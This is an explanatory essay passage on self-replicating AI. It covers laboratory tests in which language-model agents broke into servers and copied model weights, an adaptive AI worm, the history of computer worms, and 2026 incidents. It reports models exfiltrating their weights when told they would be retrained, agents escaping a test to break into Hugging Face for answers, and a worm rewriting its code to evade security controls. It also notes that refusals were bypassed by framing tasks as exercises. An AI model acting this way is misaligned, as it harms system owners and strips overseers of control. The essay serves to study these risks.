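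Computing time is another obstacle for larger models. Hintze had a model with 600 million parameters teach a newly built copy. After two days on a data-centre processor, the copy had only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card. Copying the weights takes far less computing but produces no variation. Even so, he thinks someone could already breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness.

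### Closed memories and the open internet

The programs in Tierra and Avida never escaped, but this is weak evidence about whether replicating AI could. Their instructions work only inside the virtual machine, and Hintze's models had no network access. The researchers chose these barriers before evolution began, and nothing in the experiments rewarded getting past them.

Some newer populations are less isolated, such as the AI agents in Spore.fun, which operate on social media and cryptocurrency markets. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasises that selection there comes from markets and online attention instead of a test that researchers designed. But people still supply the money, and the agents would stop multiplying if people stopped buying their tokens. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent may have two "children" only when the market values it highly enough,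 and that the holders of its tokens then vote on the children's characteristics.

The cost of computing can also limit growth. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that simulated agents with plenty of food multiplied exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers ran this part with only one model, GPT-4o-mini, because unlimited growth would have been too expensive. An AI on hijacked machines would avoid this limit, since the machines' owners would pay.

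Many populations also stop producing much that is new. When Tierra favoured neither short nor long programs, they stayed near their original length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800. Ray saw no further large shift in size in those runs, although programs in a run that favoured length grew past 23,000 instructions. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs that fight for control of a virtual machine, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. These results count against the prediction that evolving AI would acquire one dangerous ability after another, but they are less reassuring about an AI that already has the abilities it needs when it escapes.

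The biggest difference from the open internet is that almost nobody defended the memory. Tierra's reaper doesn't change its methods when programs evolve, and no owner wants the space back. Ofria is the exception, and he needed three attempts to control programs he could pause, inspect and delete at will. He could also have ended the experiment by clearing the memory, whereas defenders of the internet would have to keep it running while removing the replicators.

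## Laboratory tests of self-replication by language models

Tierra's programs could copy themselves only inside a virtual machine. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether language models can copy themselves onto ordinary computers. The researchers usually told the models to copy themselves, so most of the results are about what models can do when asked.

### Copying onto an open machine

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves. According to Live Science, Meta's model succeeded in 50% of ten trials and Alibaba's in 90%, but ten trials are too few to be sure that one model was better. The researchers gave the models software for planning and for running commands. The models got past some obstacles without help, for instance by closing programs that interfered or restarting the computer.

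The task was fairly easy, however, because the models already controlled the computer and mostly had to copy files and start a program, in roughly 30 steps. In March 2025, Pan and colleagues, from the same university, tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate, so the first result wasn't limited to two models. But the researchers still gave the systems access to the target machine.

AISI ran seven leading models on RepliBench, a benchmark by Black and colleagues that tests the parts of replication separately. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and to keep their access. One task tests whether an agent can set up copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same.

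Scores have risen quickly since the first tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's finding that measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

A model can score well on separate replication tasks and still be unlikely to replicate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but it was allowed ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts at a task will solve it within ten attempts about half the time. Replication also requires every step to work. If four steps each work half the time, all four will work in only about 6% of attempts, unless the agent can retry failed steps.

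### Getting in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested agents that had to break into the target before copying anything. They put the agent on one simulated server and a website with a deliberate weakness on another, and told the agent which machine to attack. The agent had to find login details and install a working model on the target, along with the software and instructions that an agent needs. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

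| | Runs | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | New model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

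Critics usually say this experiment's targets were too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, likens such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree. Each website had a single simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them.

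This is a good reason not to expect an 81% success rate on real servers. But easy targets can't explain the rise from 6% to 81%, because the targets were just as easy for Opus 4, which took control of them every time. Nearly all the improvement was in moving the weights and getting the new model to run. Casanova-Mazet, one of the experts Live Science consulted, considers this rise the new part of the study.

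The 81% also isn't a rate of self-replication in Pan and colleagues' sense, because the Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights Alibaba has published. A successful run by Opus 4.6 therefore produced an agent that was much worse at making the next copy. The two Qwen models in the table did copy their own weights, so their success rates are the relevant ones for self-replication.

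O'Reilly also thinks the large transfers would expose the AI. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. In some runs, the agent downloaded them from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. The download was just as large. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on machines that run AI. O'Reilly's objection is strongest for ordinary office servers, but most of those couldn't run the model anyway.

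Refusals lowered the success rates considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it replicated in only 7% of all runs. Refusals are weak protection, since they were inconsistent and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as an exercise. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

### Copies that make copies

A replicator's copies have to make copies too. Air and colleagues tested this by taking a machine that one agent had set up and launching the next attack from it. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, again leaving out refusals. The later targets had different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

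In those tests, the researchers' software restarted the agent at each stage. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, getting into each through a different weakness, before the researchers ended the experiment. Each copy ran on its own weights and launched the next attack itself.

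This meets Pan and colleagues' definition, and it is good evidence that a language model can replicate for several generations without help, but not that it usually would. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the tests on the first target, only one chain in 27 would get that far. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the agent would find the next target under the same name.

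*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to find its way around a network and work out how to attack each machine it encounters. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines on average and put working copies of its agent on 20.4. The longest line of descent had seven generations.

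Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take full control of a machine succeeded, but it still spread because copies kept returning to machines that other copies had failed to enter, and nobody stopped them. The researchers had written software to make installation easier because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this by itself. With that software, 88% of installations on captured machines succeeded.

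Most of these copies didn't have a model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable graphics processor, and agents on the others had to send their questions elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers used a shared pool of processors to answer all the questions during the main runs. In separate tests, the worm set up its model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The main runs are therefore much better evidence that agents can spread than that models can. On a real network, agents without a model would work only as long as they could reach a machine that had one.

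The worm's numbers rose roughly linearly at first, then levelled off as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect. Simple models predict exponential growth instead, but the network was too small to show much of it, since a population that doubled steadily would fill 33 machines in about five doublings.

The copies also didn't compete. Before attacking a machine, an agent reserved it so that no other copy would attack it, and the copies shared any passwords they found. Guan and colleagues designed this cooperation, so we can't infer from it whether independently evolving variants would cooperate or compete.

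The worm could exploit security holes that became public only after its model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with such holes and gave the worm published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This supports the concern that a single published discovery could help every copy at once.

### Running on cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto experiments relied on data-centre or workstation graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. In an October 2026 study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman investigated whether a replicator could manage with ordinary household devices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a month earlier that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year, according to The Korea Times, and the study appeared to be the first attempt to explain how.

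One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, which cost $55 each according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. None had more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split Google's Gemma 4 26B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across the boxes, putting two of its layers on each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, writing a 100-token command takes more than four minutes.

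People divided up the model and installed it, so this experiment shows what the hardware can do but not what an AI could do with it. The boxes were also on the same local network. Few homes have 15 such boxes, so a real replicator would have to connect boxes in different homes over the internet, which would probably be slower still.

Another experiment tested whether an AI could get a model running on unfamiliar devices. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from a small circuit board for robotics projects to a computer with a powerful graphics card. An ordinary worm can run only on the types of hardware its author prepared it for. But Qwen was installing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, not copying itself.

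The most complete test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall that kept them off the internet. The AI had to find a device, get into it, transfer a model to it, start the model and continue to the next device. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the other trial it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻.

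The imitation devices were trivial to get into because they accepted connections without a login. Some real TV boxes ship this way, but many devices require at least a password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the success rate as an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory.

An even bigger simplification was that GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server. It was too large for the imitation devices, so it installed a model with eight billion parameters on them instead. Zhou and Freeman warn about a replicator that would be hard to shut down because it has no central point, but they could have stopped the one they tested from spreading by turning off GLM-5.2's server.

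Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments contained no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered them to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register.

Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, and nearly right about hacking, since the devices were unlocked. "No agency" seems too strong, because GLM-5.2 found the devices and handled the installation itself. His criticism also applies only to this study. Qwen3.6-27B had already broken into servers and copied its own weights in Palisade's tests, and the Toronto worm had found its own targets. Zhou and Freeman add evidence that the hardware could be much cheaper. The business professor Ethan Mollick reasonably took the study as a reminder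 to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. These models can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate.

Palisade's results make the forecast plausible. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters took control of the target in 36% of runs but never produced a working copy. Its successor, of the same size, took control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%. Qwen3.6-27B is already under Zhou and Freeman's limit and replicated in a third of its runs. However, it did so on a server with a data-centre processor, where installing a model is much easier than on a TV box.

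Even if the forecast is right, a model could match GLM-5.2 and still be unable to spread across real devices. It would have to get into password-protected devices, and a model as large as Gemma 4 26B would run very slowly unless it found better hardware.

The doubling time is also an estimate. Zhou and Freeman write of "days", but Volny notes that Anthropic hasn't publicly demonstrated a replicator that spreads between real household devices.

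### Notes passed from parent to copy

Zhou and Freeman also tested inheritance, the part of their study most relevant to the argument about evolution. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running in 45% of its attempts when it started without advice. The researchers then let each generation leave notes for the next. Volny reports that the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, and Digital Trends gives 84% for the fifth generation. Several news reports describe a rise "from 45% to 84%", which uses the top of that range.

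Digital Trends compares this to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. The comparison is apt because later generations did better by reading about earlier attempts, without any change to their weights. The experiment therefore confirms one of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main premises, that AI can inherit what its predecessors learned.

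The experiment doesn't show natural selection, because a single line of agents could improve by using notes from earlier agents, without competing against any others. The notes were about installing software, so the experiment also isn't evidence that harmful traits would spread.

Better notes could still determine whether a population grows. Suppose R is proportional to the success rate and starts at 0.6, so the population is shrinking. If the success rate rises from 45% to 84%, R rises to 1.12 and the population grows. If it rises only to 61%, R reaches 0.81 and the population still dies out. The range Volny reports includes both outcomes.

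This kind of improvement is also limited, because a success rate of 45% can only slightly more than double. After that, notes would have to help in some other way, such as by making installation faster or describing how to enter new kinds of device. Five generations are too few to tell whether the notes would keep improving, level off, or accumulate mistakes.

On several occasions, the Toronto worm rewrote its own code, not just its notes, after a failed attempt. In some cases it did so to get around security controls on the machine it was using. Nobody had instructed it to improve itself. Because of this, Guan and colleagues put all their containment outside the simulated machines, where the worm couldn't reach it, and stopped relying on the worm's own records of its spread. If an agent copies its code after such a change, its descendants inherit the change. But the researchers weren't testing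 whether useful changes accumulate, and a few rewrites in week-long runs don't show that they do.

### Copying without being asked

A person who released a worm could tell it to replicate, but an AI that escaped from a company on its own initiative would need a tendency to copy itself as well as the ability to do so. Air and colleagues call this tendency "propensity" to distinguish it from capability.

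Researchers have found self-replication by language models in special conditions. According to Air and colleagues, Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao found in a 2025 experiment that more than half of the language models they tested tried to replicate when the models were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In an older experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developers would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

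These results make it hard to argue that language models would replicate only if someone told them to. But the researchers created the pressure or supplied the documents, and AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models became much more capable. Boudry's claim that today's AI has no drive to reproduce fits AISI's observations fairly well but fits the other experiments less well, unless he counts those as cases of a model acting out a story that people gave it.

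A model's tendency to replicate itself matters less for growth, because once a criminal has started a worm, each copy can pass the same instructions to the next, as the agents in Palisade's chain did.

### Growth and selection

In separate experiments, language models have copied their own weights onto machines they broke into, spread through a vulnerable network for several generations, and left notes that helped later generations. The model that copied its own weights across three borders needed expensive processors, while the agent that spread a model to imitation household devices stayed on its server. In NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, Zhou and Freeman say that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

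None of the experiments tested whether a population could sustain itself while people tried to remove it. Nobody deleted copies during the tests, so the population couldn't shrink. The researchers had also made sure that every target was vulnerable.

A simple formula shows how much these two choices matter. Suppose that a copy makes $n$ attempts before somebody removes it, that a fraction $f$ of the machines it tries are both vulnerable and powerful enough, and that its attempts on those machines succeed with probability $s$. Then

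$$R = n f s.$$

Air and colleagues found that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy would make 240 attempts in ten days. If a third of its attempts on suitable machines succeeded, R would be above 1 as long as more than one machine in 80 was suitable. If only 6% succeeded, as at the end of Palisade's chain, more than one machine in 15 would have to be suitable.

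In the laboratory $f$ was 1, but on the internet it might be tiny, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle. The estimate of $n$ could be too low or too high. An agent might recognise an unsuitable machine within seconds and make many more than 240 attempts. But if O'Reilly is right that the transfers would reveal the agent, defenders might remove it after one or two attempts.

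A replicator on household devices would be slower. If each installation took the 28 to 51 hours that Volny reports, a copy that lasted ten days could finish four to eight, and some would fail. The replicator would depend on devices that nobody checks for weeks, and forgotten TV boxes may well go unchecked that long.

The experiments also didn't test selection over many generations, because they didn't make families of replicators with different inherited traits compete. Such a test might be fairly short. Suppose that 1% of the copies in a population carry notes that raise their success rate from 45% to 84%, and that the number of offspring is proportional to the success rate. If only their descendants inherit the notes, the carriers would be the majority after eight generations, one more than in the longest lineage in the Toronto experiment.

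The instructions that copies pass on could evolve too. The Qwen models were more likely to refuse under some wordings than others, and an agent that refuses leaves no copies. If the wording changed slightly between copies, wordings that led to fewer refusals would spread, even if nobody intended it. This would be a modest example of selection removing a safeguard because it hinders copying, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict. An experiment on an isolated network could test for this by letting the wording vary and counting refusals in each generation.

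## What computer worms and recent AI incidents show

In the laboratory tests, nobody removed copies and every target was vulnerable. Computer worms have spread for decades without these advantages, so their history is the best evidence of how self-copying programs do on real networks.

In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox wrote five worms for useful tasks such as posting announcements. Moore, Shannon and Brown recount in *Code-Red* that researchers gave up on such tools after realising how much damage a malfunctioning worm could do. At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected. By 00:30, computers across the United States were slowing to a halt.

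The table compares Morris's worm with four later ones. The figures for Code Red come mostly from Moore, Shannon and Brown, those for Slammer from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), and those for Mirai from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues).

| | Early growth | Peak size | What stopped the growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
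| Morris (1988) | Across the US within hours | Perhaps 6,000 machines | Administrators disconnected machines and shared fixes | Nothing known |
| Code Red (2001) | Doubled every 23 to 37 minutes | 359,000 machines in under 14 hours | Few targets left, then a built-in stop | Monthly returns for years |
| Slammer (2003) | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 machines | Clogged connections and few targets left | Some attacks as late as 2016 |
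| Conficker (2008) | Millions of machines in about two months | Estimates from 5 to 15 million | Patches and few targets left | Nearly a million machines six years later |
| Mirai (2016) | Doubled every 75 minutes | 600,000 devices | Few targets left, then patches and action by network operators | 100,000 devices after three months, and variants for years |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The Morris worm figure comes from a guess that it had infected a tenth of the internet, which posts such as *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* later repeated. Estimates for Conficker vary because researchers counted internet addresses, and one machine can use several addresses while many machines can share one.

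All five worms stopped growing, most quickly. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes but had reached only 64,500 by the twentieth hour. If it had doubled every 75 minutes after the first ten, it would have passed 600 million by then. The doubling time at the start of an outbreak is therefore a poor predictor of its eventual size.

A worm can persist without continuing to grow. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in 2015 that the Conficker worm was still on nearly a million machines, although its creators had abandoned it and a coalition of companies had taken over the web addresses from which it fetched instructions. It had lasted six years without evolving or being maintained. This strongly supports the claim that a replicator can persist whatever people do.

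The damage depended more on what the worms did than on how fast they spread. Slammer, the fastest, carried no destructive instructions and did harm mainly by flooding networks. Mirai took over devices with little computing power, such as security cameras and home routers, but its operators used them to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the operators were targeting Sony's PlayStation Network, but the attack also made Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many people in the United States and parts of Europe.

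### Code Red and the logistic curve

Code Red infected web servers by trying internet addresses at random. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to the number of attacks one site received each hour. In the best fit, each infected server found 1.8 others an hour at first, so the number of infected servers doubled in 23 minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues cite a doubling time of 37 minutes. On the fitted curve, the infected share of vulnerable servers rises from 0.5% to 99.5% in about six hours.

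The real outbreak followed the curve closely. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. Moore, Shannon and Brown, who monitored a large block of unused addresses, got a similar fit with a rate of 1.6. Their data departed from the curve near the top, partly because of this built-in limit and partly because people were repairing or disconnecting servers, which the simple model does not include.

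Servers with wrong clocks kept the worm alive, and it began spreading again on 1 August, this time at a rate of only 0.7. Random guesses find fewer victims when fewer servers are vulnerable, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that people had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers. But Moore, Shannon and Brown counted 275,000 infected addresses on the first day, 77% as many as in July. The model describes the shape of the outbreak better than the number of vulnerable servers, though both studies indicate that patching had reduced that number.

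An earlier version of Code Red had barely spread. Every copy generated the same "random" list of addresses, so new copies mostly retried machines that others had already infected or failed to infect. Somebody corrected this and changed little else, and the new version infected 359,000 machines in a day. A replicator that seems harmless because it spreads slowly could therefore cause an epidemic after one small change. A person made the change to Code Red, but an AI agent that noticed its copies attacking the same machines might make it too.

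### Why most viruses never spread

Famous worms are unusual in how widely they spread. IBM tracked infections on several hundred thousand office PCs for six years (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995, *Computer Viruses*). Researchers knew of thousands of viruses for the DOS operating system, but fewer than 10% had turned up in a real incident. In the latest year of data, ten viruses caused over two-thirds of incidents. About a hundred others caused the rest, and most of those appeared only once.

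Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White had given the main reason in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993): many viruses were below the epidemic threshold, which is an R of 1. Suppose a virus reaches a new PC every ten weeks on average, and users remove it after eight. Its R is 0.8, and a single introduction infects an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-R} = 5$$

Some computer viruses die out after infecting a limited number of PCs, and chance eliminates many of the others. By the extinction formula, a virus with an R of 1.2 that starts on one PC has an 83% chance of disappearing.

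The 10% figure probably understates how successful viruses were. Some virus writers sent their work straight to antivirus researchers, so those viruses never had a chance to spread. IBM's sample also resembled large American companies, which dealt with infections better than most households did.

Early computer viruses spread by floppy disk, mostly within small circles of people, and even the successful ones took months or years to become common. Kephart, White and Chess (1993) found in *Computers and epidemiology* that they spread far more slowly than the exponential rate some had claimed. White and colleagues remarked in 1995 that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records". The 1993 measurements were sound for viruses spread by floppy disk, but in 2001 the Code Red worm did grow exponentially, because it could reach any server on the internet directly.

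White and colleagues also found that antivirus software worked well within organisations but didn't explain the big changes in which viruses were common worldwide. Changes in computers mattered more. Brain, one of the first DOS viruses, infected floppy disks but not hard disks. It spread around the world while people started their PCs from floppies, then became rare once PCs started from hard disks. Brain couldn't adapt to the change, and viruses that people had written to infect hard disks replaced it.

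### When malware competes

After infecting a device, Mirai shut down competing malware and closed the entry point it had used. In late September 2016 somebody published its code, and other criminals began to run their own versions, which also removed one another from devices. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. Some operators used their botnets to attack each other's servers.

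By mid-October, two newer botnets had overtaken the original, judging by traffic at one large American internet provider. The total number of Mirai infections still rose, from between 200,000 and 300,000 in September to 600,000 at the end of November, after a variant began to exploit a security hole in home routers. As the competition equations would suggest, competition changed who controlled the devices, and the total grew when the new hole made more devices available.

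Among the variants, one group added new passwords rapidly but ranked only 19th of the 33 by traffic, while the group with the most traffic showed no sign of changing its code. This is some evidence that faster change doesn't always bring success, although people chose the changes and traffic at one provider is a rough measure of size.

By the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 Mirai infections remained. The losses were concentrated in a few networks, such as Telefónica Colombia's, which lost 98.5% of its infected devices. This suggests that network operators had stepped in. However, Antonakakis and colleagues identified Mirai by an unusual feature of how it searched for devices to infect, so a device taken over by different malware would have dropped out of their count. Hajime, a rival worm that infected similar devices and blocked Mirai's usual ways in, had infected almost 300,000 by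 April, according to the security company Kaspersky, so the total number of hijacked devices may not have fallen.

The supply of such devices has not run out since. The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million of them at its peak, over three times as many as Mirai.

Code Red also had to compete with Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001 and used the same security hole. Code Red II held the original back for a while. It restarted the machines it infected, which would have erased Code Red, since Code Red existed only in memory. But Code Red II was programmed to stop on 1 October, and Code Red remained active after that. The two worms could also infect the same machine. Of the infected machines that attacked one Californian laboratory, Staniford and colleagues found about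 20,000 that had carried two different worms.

The clearest test of using one worm to fight another came in August 2003. A worm called Blaster was spreading through a hole in Windows when somebody released Welchia, which entered through the same hole, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia's searches for new machines flooded networks with traffic, disrupting Air Canada's check-in desks and a network used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. The patches it installed made machines safer, and it was programmed to delete itself in 2004. But until then, many machines were simply infected with Welchia instead of Blaster, and Blaster was still spreading a year later. This is a reason to worry that benign AIs used to hunt feral ones might do damage too.

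Malware can reduce other malware more effectively by alarming people. In early 1992, newspapers and television warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hard disks on 6 March. People rushed to check their PCs and found other viruses far more often than Michelangelo. The most common, Stoned, turned up about three times as often. White and colleagues think the worldwide virus population fell within days, though it later recovered. Ecologists call a similar effect apparent competition, in which one species harms another by attracting a predator that eats both. A conspicuous AI replicator might likewise provoke a clean-up that also removed less noticeable ones.

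### What the incidents of 2026 add

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a company test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, apparently to look for the test's answers.

Breaking in is one step in replication, but this account doesn't describe agents installing copies of themselves at Hugging Face. Without copies, there would be no lines of descent for selection to act on. METR reported that the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so they could learn from one another. That learning could speed up evolution in a population that was already replicating.

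Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure the same month. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environments connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. This wasn't replication either, but laboratory experiments on replication are also safe only if the isolation works. The same mistake in a test of a working replicator could release it.

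Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, thinks "several breakout events" in 2026 have settled whether AI worms are plausible, according to Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*. He doesn't name the events there. Break-ins make AI worms more plausible, but they don't show that an AI can keep copying itself from one victim to the next.

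As of December 2026, no case of self-replicating AI spreading outside a laboratory had been publicly confirmed. In October, 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reported that Anthropic had stressed that fully autonomous self-replicating AI didn't yet exist.

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that no AI replicator has spread the way Code Red or Mirai did, because such worms send out enormous numbers of detectable probes. Antonakakis and colleagues traced Mirai back to its first day by watching 4.7 million unused internet addresses. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that there are no small numbers of AI copies spreading quietly. An AI that doubled once a day would grow about 10,000 times more slowly than Slammer, and Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a slow worm whose traffic looked normal could take over more than 10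 million machines.

Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the Mirai study, told Engadget that Anthropic's experiment didn't involve full propagation. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. Mirai suggests that such a botnet could still grow large. Its infected devices only searched for victims and reported them to a server, and a separate program then installed the malware. Mirai still reached 600,000 devices, though defenders could shut down the central servers it relied on.

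Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the biggest current threat was human attackers using AI to improve their hacking, rather than AI going rogue.

### Worms that could not rewrite themselves

People have written self-copying programs for more than five decades, but almost all of them kept the abilities their authors gave them. Mirai, for example, gained a new way into routers because a person added it. Bailey notes that Mirai could run on many kinds of device, but that people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. He sees the possibility of AI doing this work as new, although he doesn't find Anthropic's demonstration of it compelling.

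There were small exceptions. In the 1990s the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described viruses in Word documents that picked up copying errors, or parts of other viruses, and kept spreading. These accidents mostly produced damaged versions of existing viruses. Word's macro language tolerated errors better than machine code does, so these cases are consistent with Tom Ray's view that most machine code is too brittle to evolve.

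The record is therefore a biased sample. It includes only programs that spread visibly enough for people to notice, and most of them couldn't adapt, while the defenders could. It is still quite good evidence that self-replicating programs persist, even for AI, because an ability to adapt should make them harder to eradicate. It is less useful for predicting whether growth would level off, since the worms ran out of targets partly because they couldn't find new kinds of targets.

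AI replicators would also be harder to spread than worms because they are so much larger. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of internet traffic. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models in Palisade's tests, are about 300 million times as large, and far fewer machines can run them than could run Slammer.

Mirai's router variant gives a rough idea of how adaptation could affect a worm's spread. It appeared on 26 November 2016 and roughly doubled the number of infections within days. By 10 December, patches had brought infections in the newly affected European networks back down. A replicator that found a comparable security hole once a year would jump in population and then shrink again, but one that found a hole every week would start each new wave before defenders had dealt with the last.

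## Whether defences can adapt as fast as replicating AI

People were arguing about whether defences could keep up with self-replicating machines long before language models existed. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if one machine and its copies each replicated every 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion after ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first. He feared that machines able to digest almost anything could spread like pollen and turn all living things to dust in days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem. Drexler proposed an "active shield" of other tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, much as an immune system does with germs.

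Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the problem to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work because a replicator can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He didn't trust active shields because they might attack the living world by mistake, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease.

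The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied the same year that the world already had an artificial replicator, the computer virus. Defences had largely kept pace, despite fears that viruses would ruin computer networks. He also answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill. He argued that because they are fairly harmless, more people are willing to write them and society puts less effort into stopping them, so deadlier replicators would meet stronger defences.

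Networks have indeed survived, but the worms of the following years often reached most of their targets before anyone could respond, and defenders caught up afterwards. A late response is good enough when an administrator can repair the infected web servers, but it would be useless against gray goo. Kurzweil's comparison therefore works better for replicating AI than for the nanomachines he had in mind, as long as the damage an AI does can be repaired.

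Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, gave a different reason for optimism in 2000. Self-replicating machines that take living matter apart, known as gray goo, would give off heat. He estimated that gray goo would need about 20 months to consume everything if it warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the amount climate monitoring would notice at once. Faster goo would run hotter, so people would detect it sooner. The argument is attractive because no replicator can evolve a way around the conservation of energy, but people might detect gray goo and still be unable to stop it.

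Drexler later concluded that such machines were unnecessary. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a desktop factory could do the same work while fixed in place and dependent on outside chemicals and instructions. Gray goo would then be very unlikely to arise by accident, though somebody could still make it on purpose.

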